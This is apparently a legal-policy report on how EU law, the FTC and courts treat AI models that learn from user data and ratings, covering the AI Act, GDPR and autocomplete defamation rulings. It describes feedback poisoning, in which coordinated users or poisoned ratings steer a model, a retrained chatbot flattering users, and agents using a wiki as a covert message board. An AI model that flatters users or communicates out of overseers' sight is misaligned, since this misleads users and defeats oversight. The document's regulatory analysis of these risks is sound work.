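The case closest to chatbot training is Amazon's $25 million settlement over its voice assistant Alexa, also in 2023. The FTC and the Justice Department alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely and failed to honour parents' requests to delete them. Under the settlement, Amazon may not create or improve its data products with voice recordings that people have asked it to delete. This protects users who withdraw a conversation better than most chatbot terms do, but it binds only Amazon.

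The FTC has since become more reluctant to burden AI companies. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, partly because it considered the order an undue burden on innovation. That case did not involve training data, and Section 5 still applies in 2026. FTC orders usually last 20 years, so Everalbum's restrictions run until 2041 unless the commission reopens that order too.

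### What deletion can undo

Destroying a model removes everything it learned from the disputed data, so nobody has to identify what that was. This could be an effective remedy for a person harmed by a model whose behaviour users had changed. But it also destroys the useful parts of the model, and regulators have mostly used it against small or specialised systems. In January 2025, for example, the PIPC (2025) ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a customer scoring model built on data it had received without users' consent.

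The EDPB confirms that European regulators can order a developer to erase a model, but they must first consider milder measures such as deleting part of the dataset or retraining. A regulator would probably hesitate to order the erasure of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users because it was trained on some chats without a legal basis.

Under the same opinion, unlawful training on personal data should also not affect a model's later use if the developer can show that the finished model is anonymous and processes no personal data when it runs. The GDPR does not apply to running such a model, although the regulator can still punish the developer for the training. The model could therefore keep behaviour it learned from users' chats, such as flattering users or favouring one brand.

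European regulators investigating a developer can demand access to its internal records, which could include the ratings used to train each version and the tests that compared it with the previous one. In the cases above, the regulators needed to know where the data came from and what people had been told, but had no legal reason to trace a particular behaviour to particular users.

If everyone in the group that used ratings to smear the shopkeeper had read a clear notice and agreed to the training, the developer would have met its duties to all of them. The shopkeeper would still have some rights under the GDPR, because a false statement about a named person is inaccurate personal data. He could demand that the developer correct or erase it, and the developer might respond by blocking answers that contain his name. If the group had attacked a medicine or a political party instead, the false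 answers would not be about an identifiable person, so a data protection regulator would have no inaccurate personal data to correct.

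## The EU AI Act on high-risk systems that keep learning

Data protection law mainly governs where a developer gets its training data. The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), also governs how some AI systems behave after release, including those that keep learning from new data. Providers of these systems will have to plan for changes, guard against data poisoning and monitor the results. These rules cover only "high-risk" uses, which exclude ordinary chatbots. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

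### Which systems are high-risk

Some AI systems are high-risk because they are products such as medical devices or lifts, or safety components of them, and EU safety law requires an outside body to check the product. Others are high-risk because of their purpose. Annex III of the Act lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who can get a loan.

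A general chatbot is not on the Act's list of high-risk systems, even if it gives a tenant the wrong notice period or calls a shopkeeper a swindler. Separate rules apply to the models behind such chatbots. But a company that builds a tool for filtering job applicants on top of a chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

Providers can exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that this exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, so a tool that ranks job candidates would almost certainly be high-risk.

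Recruitment is a useful example because outsiders supply the training data. Suppose a vendor sells a retail chain a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Each January, the vendor retrains it on the past year's applications and the recruiters' shortlisting decisions. Under the Act, the vendor is the provider and the retail chain is the deployer. The scenario adapts one in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 paper by information systems professor Daniel Schnurr for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank.

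### What counts as a substantial modification

The definition of an AI system in the European Union's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024) includes the phrase "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Adaptiveness means the ability to learn and change while in use. Because of the word "may", the definition also covers systems whose weights stay frozen.

Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Providers of recruitment tools do this assessment themselves. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor.

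Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The law treats a substantially modified system as new and requires a new conformity assessment. But CERRE points out that under the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, a company need not repeat tests on anything the change did not affect.

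A system that keeps learning could need constant reassessment, so Article 43(4) exempts pre-determined changes. The provider must have settled these changes, and their effect on performance, at the initial assessment. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe the changes in detail and to include the measures that will keep the system compliant.

The European Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That fits a system that updates itself better than one that engineers retrain every January. The vendor may not need the exception, though, because the definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes the provider foresaw or planned. Either way, the vendor must have addressed the retraining in its initial assessment.

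### Changes inside and outside the plan

Suppose the vendor's plan allows retraining once a year on the same kinds of data, with two limits. On a fixed set of old applications, the tool must agree with experienced recruiters at least 85% of the time. Each age group's shortlisting rate must also be at least 90% of the rate for the most successful group. If a new version fails either test, the vendor keeps the old one. (The Act sets no such figures, and these are invented.)

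In the first January, agreement rises from 86% to 88%, and the lowest rate for any age group is 93% of the highest. This change is within the plan, so the vendor can release the new version without another conformity assessment, even though every weight in the model may have changed.

Later the retail chain decides to use the tool to choose existing employees for promotion. It adds performance reviews, attendance records and a feature that analyses videos of candidates. CERRE says changes like these are likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate them. The tool now has a different purpose and uses data that nobody tested the original model on.

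A scheduled retraining can also produce a result outside the vendor's plan. For example, the new version might shortlist the oldest applicants at only 75% of the highest group's rate. As long as the vendor keeps the old version, the tool in use has not changed. If the vendor releases the new one, it can hardly claim to have pre-determined this result, because its plan covered the retraining procedure but ruled out the result.

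### When applicants act together

Now suppose job seekers in an online forum agree to describe their experience with an unusual phrase, such as "stock stewardship". The first to use it are strong candidates, and recruiters shortlist many of them on their merits. At the next retraining, the tool learns to treat the phrase as a good sign. Hardt and colleagues showed in experiments that a group can influence a model this way by changing only the text of its members' résumés.

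The effect can reinforce itself. Suppose the chain shortlists 200 of 2,000 applicants, and 100 applicants use the phrase. If the phrase made no difference, about 10 of those 100 would be shortlisted. If the retrained tool favours the phrase enough to shortlist 40 of them, it appears in 20% of shortlisted applications but only 5% of all applications. The vendor trains the next version on those decisions, which strengthens the association and pushes equally good applicants who have never heard of the forum down the ranking.

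Article 15(4) covers this kind of feedback loop, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Providers developing systems that keep learning must eliminate that risk or reduce it as far as possible, and address any loops that remain. The vendor could, for instance, train partly on applications that recruiters judged without seeing the tool's ranking.

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to be resilient against deliberate attacks by "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses to alter the systems' results. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. A fraudster who submits 500 invented applications fits this description well, but the forum does not, because the chain invited the forum's members to apply and what they wrote may be true. The duty on feedback loops is more useful against coordinated influence because it does not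 depend on anyone's motive. Neither duty requires the vendor to guarantee that its tool will never learn something wrong.

The vendor may need data on applicants' ethnicity or health to find out whom the drift hurts, and EU law protects such data especially strictly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, lets providers use it to detect and correct bias if no other data will do, but they must delete it once the bias is corrected. The same permission now extends, in narrow circumstances, to other AI systems and models, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". It is already in force, but it does not require anyone outside the high-risk category to look for bias.

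### Whether drift is a "change"

The wording of the Act supports calling the result a change, even though nobody at the vendor or the retail chain decided to favour the phrase. Article 3(23) does not require that anyone intended the change, and Recital 128 calls for a new assessment "whenever a change occurs" that may affect compliance. The recital also describes automatic learning as a kind of change. If undirected learning did not count, the exception for pre-determined changes would be largely unnecessary. Article 12 also supports this reading, since it requires logs that help identify situations that may result in a substantial modification.

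One argument against counting drift as a substantial modification is that "modification" usually means something a person does, and Article 25 refers to people who "make" a substantial modification. A very broad reading could also force a reassessment whenever applicants' habits shifted enough to affect compliance. The text gives stronger support for counting drift, but no court has had to decide the question. Yearly retraining is a simpler case because the vendor chose to release the new weights, even if it did not know everything the model had learned. The question arises most directly when a system updates itself without anyone approving each version.

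It is much harder to argue that a system has changed if its weights stay the same. If the vendor stops retraining and all the applicants discover the phrase, the ranking becomes less useful, but the tool itself is the same. CERRE describes a similar problem in a hospital. A routine update to a system that scores patients' surgical risk alters the scores that a second system uses to watch for complications. The second system may then perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Monitoring would have to catch this decline, because it probably would not count as a substantial modification.

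Even if the drift counts as a change, it is a substantial modification only if it also falls outside the plan and affects compliance. The forum's influence would exceed the vendor's limits if older applicants lost out badly, but not if those who lost out were people of every age who did not use the forum. If the plan said only "retrained yearly on new applications", the vendor might argue that any result was planned. The requirement in Annex IV to describe how the system will stay compliant is the best answer to that argument.

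The applicants would be unlikely to bear any responsibility under the Act, and the provider's duties would almost certainly stay with the vendor. Under Article 25, an "other third-party" who makes a substantial modification can become the provider, which, read literally, might include the forum's members. But it would be absurd to expect job seekers to carry out a conformity assessment of a tool they cannot inspect.

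### Who must do what after release

Under Article 13, the vendor must give the retail chain instructions that cover the tool's accuracy, known risks, maintenance and any pre-determined changes. Providers of most Annex III systems must also put these instructions in a public EU database, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. A rejected applicant could therefore find in them how the vendor planned to change the tool, but not what the latest retraining had changed.

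The retail chain has its own duties under Article 26. It must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system. If it controls the data that go into the tool, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the tool endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must inform the vendor and the authorities and stop using it.

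The chain must also keep the tool's logs for a suitable period of at least six months. That minimum is shorter than one retraining cycle, so if an applicant complains in November about a version released in January, the chain may already have deleted the records from the spring.

Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to a deployer that makes a substantial modification. If the vendor's plan allows retraining on the chain's own applications, the chain remains a deployer. If the chain adds the promotion data without such a plan, it probably becomes the provider and has to do the new assessment. The vendor must then help, which under the European Union's 2026 regulation includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. The regulation also made breaches of these duties subject to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide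 turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller companies.

This help depends on the vendor knowing about the change. CERRE notes that the Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. The vendor might keep improving its own version without learning that a customer's altered copy had started to discriminate.

Article 72 requires the vendor to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its life to check whether the tool still complies. This monitoring would be the most likely way to discover the forum's influence, provided the vendor looked for it, but a check that measured only overall accuracy could miss it. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

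If monitoring reveals a serious incident, Article 73 requires the provider to report it. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so discrimination against older applicants could qualify. The provider must report as soon as it finds a causal link between the tool and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. Deadlines are shorter for deaths and some other cases. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists the guidance on these reports as a draft.

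The vendor must also investigate the incident. During the investigation, it may not, before informing the authorities, alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. This helps preserve evidence, but the rule restricts how the vendor investigates and does not expressly require it to stop a scheduled retraining.

In 2026, regulators gained another way to preserve evidence. When the same company or corporate group develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office usually supervises that system. The office can order the company to explain the system and to keep any data and documents the office considers necessary. Such an order could cover the ratings behind each version, but only from the date the office issued it. National authorities would supervise the recruitment vendor if it had built its tool on another company's model.

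### Updates, modifications and broad plans

Much of this depends on where a routine update ends and a substantial modification begins, which the Act leaves vague. CERRE gives four variants of the recruitment example in which the answer is uncertain:

| Change | Why it is hard to classify |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies | The purpose is similar, but the tool affects more people |
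| The retailer retrains it on the last 12 months of applications | The data are of the same kind, but results may shift between demographic groups |
| The retailer adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off | The vendor provided these settings, and no code or training data change |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one | The tool does the same job, but its accuracy may change significantly |

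In the last variant, consumers' ratings of a chatbot could affect how the recruitment tool reads a CV. The vendor must have a written agreement with the underlying model's developer on the information the vendor needs to comply, but the Act does not explicitly require that information to include the effect of user feedback.

It is also unclear how the Act applies if a vendor A/B tests a new version on real applications. According to CERRE, a regulator could treat the test either as research on a new version or as the release of a modified system. The Act exempts most research before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a separate procedure for such tests, which requires a plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved.

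Providers can reduce the uncertainty by writing broad plans. CERRE observes that the scope of the initial assessment is a strategic choice, because it determines who will have to reassess the system later. A provider that plans for many kinds of retraining can carry them all out without a new assessment. If the plan leaves out customers' changes, a customer that makes one may become the provider instead. Providers therefore have a reason to cover many of their own changes in the plan but few of anyone else's.

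A broad plan should take more work to prepare, since the vendor must show that the tool will remain compliant under every change the plan allows. This does less to discourage broad plans when the vendor assesses itself, because an authority may not read the plan until something has gone wrong.

CERRE recommends that routine changes generally not count as substantial modifications, so that companies are not afraid to improve their systems. This would suit its corporate members. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that supported or gave input to the series in which the paper appeared, although CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for its contents. The argument still has some merit, because a vendor that feared reassessment might leave a known bias uncorrected.

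The paper also suggests periodically checking whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification, a safeguard companies may like less. If a plan lets the oldest group's relative shortlisting rate fall by two percentage points at each retraining, five permitted updates could take it from 95% to 85%. A limit measured against the original version would prevent this more simply, and the Commission could recommend one in its guidelines.

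### What applies in December 2026

The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III (Articles 6 to 27). Other relevant articles already apply, but they have little practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems also apply.

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Definitions, including substantial modification (Article 3) | 2 February 2025 |
| Conformity assessment and pre-determined changes (Article 43), monitoring and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | 2 August 2026, with little practical effect yet |
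| High-risk classification, requirements and duties for Annex III uses (Articles 6 to 27) | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union justified the delay partly by the lack of technical standards and national authorities. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that more than 110 European businesses had also lobbied for a two-year pause, largely because guidance and standards were missing. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management, among those the Commission requested.

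The guidelines on substantial modification, which matter most for retraining, also seem to be missing. The Commission promised them for 2026 in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. CERRE still described them as forthcoming in June, and by early December there was no sign that the Commission had published even a draft. The Commission did publish its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, more than three months after the legal deadline. That draft covers only which systems are high-risk, as the lawyers Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*.

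Under the amended Article 111, a system released before the high-risk rules start to apply is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

If the recruitment vendor releases its tool in November 2027, it could argue that yearly retraining does not change the tool's design. The original Act's preamble equates a significant change with a substantial modification, but the test for a substantial modification compares the change with the initial conformity assessment, which this tool would never have had. A regulator could argue that, because no retraining plan was assessed, the first retraining that affects compliance brings the tool under the Act. Until the Commission or a court decides the question, vendors of learning systems have a reason to release them before the deadline.

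## The EU AI Act on general-purpose models and chatbots

The companies behind the main chatbots must publish whether they train on users' conversations, and since August 2026 the European Commission can fine them if they don't. The AI Act doesn't require them to tell the public when retraining changes how a chatbot behaves. Regulators are entitled to more detailed records, as are businesses that build on the companies' models. The leading developers were slow to publish even the short public version.

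### Why chatbots escape the high-risk rules

The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk mostly by their purpose, and an ordinary chatbot serves none of the purposes it lists. The chatbot's developer therefore does not need a conformity assessment or an assessed plan for retraining, and has no explicit duty to guard against data poisoning.

Three other articles apply instead. Article 53 covers the provider of any general-purpose model, Article 55 adds duties for the most advanced models, and Article 50 covers the chatbot. A company such as OpenAI, which makes both the model and the chatbot, must comply with all three.

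The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb for which models are general-purpose. A model qualifies if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (individual calculations). The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which makes its provider subject to Article 55. Releasing a chatbot on the web counts as putting its underlying model on the market. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

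Articles 53 and 55 have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Records for regulators and business customers

Under Article 53, a provider must write technical documentation on the model's design, training process, data, computing power and energy use, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. National authorities can ask for it through the office.

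The provider must also give documentation to companies that build the model into their own products. According to the European Commission, it must do so unprompted and must cover the type and origin of the training data and how the data were curated. A bank that builds its own chatbot on such a model could therefore learn that consumers' conversations were among the sources. Neither the bank's customers nor the shopkeeper whom the chatbot accuses of fraud has a right to see these documents.

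Providers must keep both sets of documents up to date. Free open-source models are exempt from these two duties unless they pose systemic risk. Every provider must still publish a summary of its model's training content.

### What the public summary must contain

Providers have to write the summary on a form that the Commission issued in July 2025, in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Section 2.4 of the form deals with user data. The provider must state:

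- whether it trained the model on data from users' interactions with the model, such as their prompts (yes or no)
- whether it trained the model on data from its other services or products (yes or no)
- if so, which services or products, in general terms
- whether the data were text, images, video, audio or something else

Everything else about user data is optional, and the Commission describes the required disclosure as "minimal information". A provider does not have to disclose how many conversations it used, how it filtered them or what it trained the model to do with them. The section also excludes customer data used to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose.

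The form doesn't make clear where developers should report user ratings. A thumbs down is data from a user's interaction, so it seems to belong in section 2.4. But section 2.6, on other sources, gives "human generated data through reinforcement learning" as an example. Neither section requires developers to disclose how much weight ratings had in training.

Will Orr argues more broadly in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026) that such rules won't make companies accountable while the practices and reasoning behind AI systems stay hidden. The GPT-4o episode supports him, since outsiders didn't know how much weight OpenAI gave to users' ratings.

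Another part of the form is more useful for models that keep learning. The provider must give the latest date it collected training data and say whether it continuously trains the model on new data after that date. Readers can learn that a model is still changing, but not how often.

Providers need not include in the summary the material a model is given when it answers, such as search results, unless the model also learns from it. The Commission acknowledges in a footnote that such material may strongly influence the output, and it lets providers disclose it voluntarily. The instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts would not have appeared in a summary.

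If further training makes a summary out of date, the provider must update it every six months, or sooner if the new data require a "materially significant" change. Each version should link to the previous ones. A developer that retrains weekly could release 26 versions of its model between two updates. The update might also reveal little about users' influence, because a provider that has already ticked "yes" to training on user conversations gives the same answer however many more it has trained on since.

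### The summaries developers have published

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for published summaries in January 2026 and found four (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They also found a similar document for Phi-4 that Microsoft had not labelled as a summary under the Act. They found nothing from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

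The researchers scored the five documents on up to 242 points, 14 of them about user data. "Transparency" measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" measures whether people can find and understand it.

| Model | Developer | User data section: transparency | Whole document: transparency | Whole document: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 100% | 92.9% | 97.1% |
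| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash (Poland) | 100% | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 100% | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 100% | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 0% | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The perfect scores for user data show only that the developers completed that section of the form. A developer that trained on no user data can complete it by ticking two boxes. None of the five models is the main model behind a leading chatbot, so the scores provide little evidence of how well the form works for a company that trains on millions of conversations.

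Microsoft's document omitted the questions about user data. Microsoft answered the form's question about whether it used public datasets by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether Microsoft meant the document to satisfy the Act.

Small and open developers had shown that the form was manageable, but the richest companies had published nothing. Google and OpenAI told reporters they were still working out what the law required. In late August 2026, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that many developers had provided only cursory information or none.

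### When a retrained model is still the same model

In its guidelines, the Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run and including anything the same provider later does to the model, before or after release. A chatbot model retrained every week on users' ratings therefore legally remains the same model, even if it behaves very differently after a year.

This spares the provider from starting again with each version, but the provider must keep the technical documentation up to date. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also continuously assess and reduce that risk. A high-risk system must be assessed again after a substantial modification, but the Act has no equivalent requirement for general-purpose models.

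The broad definition may also delay disclosure. If a company pre-trained and released a model before August 2025 and has kept retraining it, the company could argue that the model is still the old one and needs no summary until August 2027. Outsiders would find this hard to dispute, because they cannot tell from a new product name whether the company did a new pre-training run.

Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The new provider's documentation and summary need to cover only the modification.

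Few companies that retrain on feedback are likely to reach that threshold. In an invented example, a model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the threshold is 10²⁴, and a company that uses the model for a customer-service chatbot retrains it each week with 10²¹ operations. Even if regulators added all the updates together, the company would need 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, to reach the threshold. Cursor's case is less clear because it retrains Composer, which is built on another company's model, far more intensively.

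The amount of computing used to retrain a model is a poor guide to whether users have shifted its behaviour, though it is a reasonable guide to whether the model has gained new abilities. Hillel and colleagues used 200 poisoned ratings to make a small model prefer false financial news, which takes very little computing. A company whose customers did the same to its chatbot would have no duties under Article 53. The model's original provider would not have to document the change either, because it didn't make it.

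### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A provider that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance in another way.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Blankvoort and colleagues also describe Meta as a signatory, but Meta publicly refused to sign in July 2025.

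Under the transparency chapter, signatories commit to updating their technical documentation when a model changes and keeping the old versions until ten years after the model's release. This is the most useful commitment for anyone trying to find out later what a developer did to a model. But it covers only descriptions of the model and its data, and does not require the developer to keep the ratings or the weights of each version.

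The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Before releasing such a model, a signatory gives the AI Office a model report explaining why it considers those risks acceptable. It must update the report if something materially undermines that reasoning, for example if further training changes what the model can do or tends to do. If the change is deliberate, the signatory must finish the update before releasing the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

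The Code names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. A campaign that turned a popular chatbot against a political party before an election might count as manipulation, but a developer could leave a campaign against one shopkeeper out of the report because it almost certainly would not count.

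Article 55 requires providers of these models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code sets deadlines for a first report, from two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. A retrained chatbot that encouraged users to stop taking their medicine could lead to such a report, though one that merely flattered them probably would not.

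| Document | Status | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary of training content | Binding | Everyone |
| Technical documentation | Binding, with an open-source exemption | The AI Office on request, and national authorities through it |
| Information for companies building on the model | Binding, with an open-source exemption | Those companies |
| Model report on systemic risks | Voluntary, under the Code | The AI Office; the public gets at most a summary |
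| Serious incident report | Binding for models with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code also requires signatories to decide who within the company oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is done properly. This helps a regulator find the right person to question, but it doesn't give an injured outsider a claim against anyone.

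### What users must be told

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. According to an August 2026 report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Companies must also label deepfakes, and providers must mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add those marks.

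These rules do not cover changes to the model. A user must be told that the tenancy advice comes from a machine, but need not be told that the advice was different last week or that it changed because of other users' corrections.

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a good test of the rules, although it came before they applied. If OpenAI released a similar update now, the flattering version would be gone within days, long before the next six-monthly summary. The summary's answer about user data would be "yes" both before and after the update. OpenAI would have to revise its model report only if the flattery undermined its case on systemic risk, and to report an incident only if serious harm followed. The AI Act would not require it to tell users about the change.

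Directive 2019/770, a separate EU law on consumer contracts, comes closer to requiring notice. It covers digital services that a business supplies over a period of time, including many that people get in exchange for personal data. If the business changes the service beyond what the contract requires, it must inform consumers clearly. If the change makes the service noticeably worse for them, it must usually also give them advance notice and a chance to cancel. It is uncertain whether retraining that alters a chatbot's tone or opinions would count as such a change. Even if it did, the directive would protect only the chatbot's customers, and the notice would not have to explain how other users contributed to the change.

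### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the main ones. The Commission can demand documents and information, test a model or have others test it, and order a provider to comply or reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and also apply to providers that refuse access to a model or give incomplete or misleading answers.

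In a suspected case of feedback poisoning, the AI Office could use these powers to obtain a developer's ratings and test results, as data protection regulators can. It would still need a possible breach of the Act to investigate, and letting users change a model's behavior is not in itself a breach. The most relevant provision may be Article 55, which requires adequate cybersecurity for systemic-risk models. The Commission describes this duty as aimed partly at preventing misuse, but it is debatable whether clicking a rating button as the developer invites users to do counts as an attack.

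The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv reported that the office asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright and contacted developers about missing training summaries. The reported questions did not cover how companies train on users' ratings.

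Incidents involving AI agents drew more attention. In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about agents that had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Providers must report without undue delay, but the Commission's spokesman would not say when the report had arrived. On 11 September he said that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) still presented these events as the law's first test.

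The office has limited capacity for detailed investigations. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported just before the powers took effect that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. That is a small team to examine the work of dozens of companies, some of which change their models every week.

The office has also opened complaint channels for the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. The shopkeeper could use the public channel to report that a developer's summary is missing or false. He would have to rely on other laws to stop the chatbot from calling him a swindler or to be compensated for the customers he has lost.

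## Court rulings on platforms, autocomplete and chatbots

If a chatbot calls a shopkeeper a swindler, he can sue its developer to make it stop. The developer may reply that users taught the model to say it. European and American law often protect online services from liability for what their users supply. German courts have mostly treated AI answers as the company's own statements, which this protection does not cover. American courts have not yet settled the question. No court appears to have ruled on a case where a group of users retrained a model.

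### Autocomplete in Germany

Search autocomplete is the closest precedent because it learns its suggestions from what the public types. In May 2010, a German businessman typed his name into Google's search box, and autocomplete suggested adding "Scientology" or "Betrug" (fraud). He ran a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics online. He said that he had nothing to do with Scientology and had never been investigated for fraud.

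Google's program counted other users' queries and suggested the combinations they had typed most often. A group could quite easily influence such a system. If 40 people a month searched for a shopkeeper's name followed by "opening hours", for example, 50 people who each typed his name followed by "fraud" could make that the top suggestion. The businessman and his company told the courts about attempts at manipulation, but the appeal court in Cologne thought these made no difference to how a reader would understand a suggestion.

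The Cologne judges dismissed the claim in 2012. In their view, a suggestion meant only that earlier users had typed the words together, or that the words appeared together on linked pages. Because that was true, they reasoned, the businessman had to tolerate the suggestion.

On 14 May 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned the lower courts' decision in *Google "Autocomplete"*. The judges reasoned that people expect a suggestion to have some real connection with the name they typed, because Google designs the feature to be helpful. The suggestions therefore implied that the man had something to do with fraud. The judges also held that the suggestions were Google's own content, so legal protection for content supplied by others did not apply. Users had typed the queries, but Google's program had analysed them, linked the words and displayed the result.

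Even so, the court did not make Google liable for every false suggestion. Writing the software was lawful business, and a defamatory pair of words could arise only if users behaved in a certain way. Google could therefore be at fault only for failing to prevent the harm. Checking every suggestion in advance would make the service unreasonably hard to run, so Google's duty to check begins when it learns of a violation. It must then also prevent similar violations.

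The court thus treated two questions separately: whose content a suggestion is, and when the company must act. By the same reasoning, a developer could lose its immunity but have no duty to act until someone complained.

*Liability for Algorithm Design & Big Data (Google Auto-complete)* (Husovec, 2013) quotes a Google spokesman who failed to understand why Google "should be responsible for the search terms used by its users". A developer whose users had trained its chatbot to smear someone would probably say much the same.

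The case went back to the appeal court in Cologne, which in April 2014 ordered Google to stop suggesting "Scientology" because the company had refused to remove it when the man first complained. The court awarded him no compensation. Austria's Supreme Court also treats autocomplete suggestions as the search engine's own content. In OGH (2016), it held that an operator is responsible for an algorithm it developed and cannot claim the immunities that Austrian law gives to search engines and to services that only transmit information.

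### Autocomplete in Hong Kong

In Hong Kong, the businessman Albert Yeung sued Google because autocomplete linked him with organised crime. English searches for his name suggested "triad", and Chinese ones suggested the names of two triad gangs, according to The Irish Times' *Hong Kong court says Emperor boss can sue Google*. Google had refused to remove the suggestions.

On 5 August 2014, Deputy Judge Marlene Ng upheld an order that let Yeung sue Google in Hong Kong, the media law blog Inforrm (2014) reported. Google argued that an algorithm had produced the autocomplete suggestions from the combinations people searched for most. The judge replied that Google "recombines and aggregates" data and can therefore count as a publisher, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong tycoon can sue Google over 'autocomplete' search suggestions, court rules*.

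Hong Kong law differs from German law mainly on notice. Under the defamation law Hong Kong inherited from England, a publisher's liability begins with publication. A company that neither knew nor had reason to know that it was spreading a libel may have a defence, but the company has to prove it. Google could therefore in principle have been liable from the first time it displayed the suggestion.

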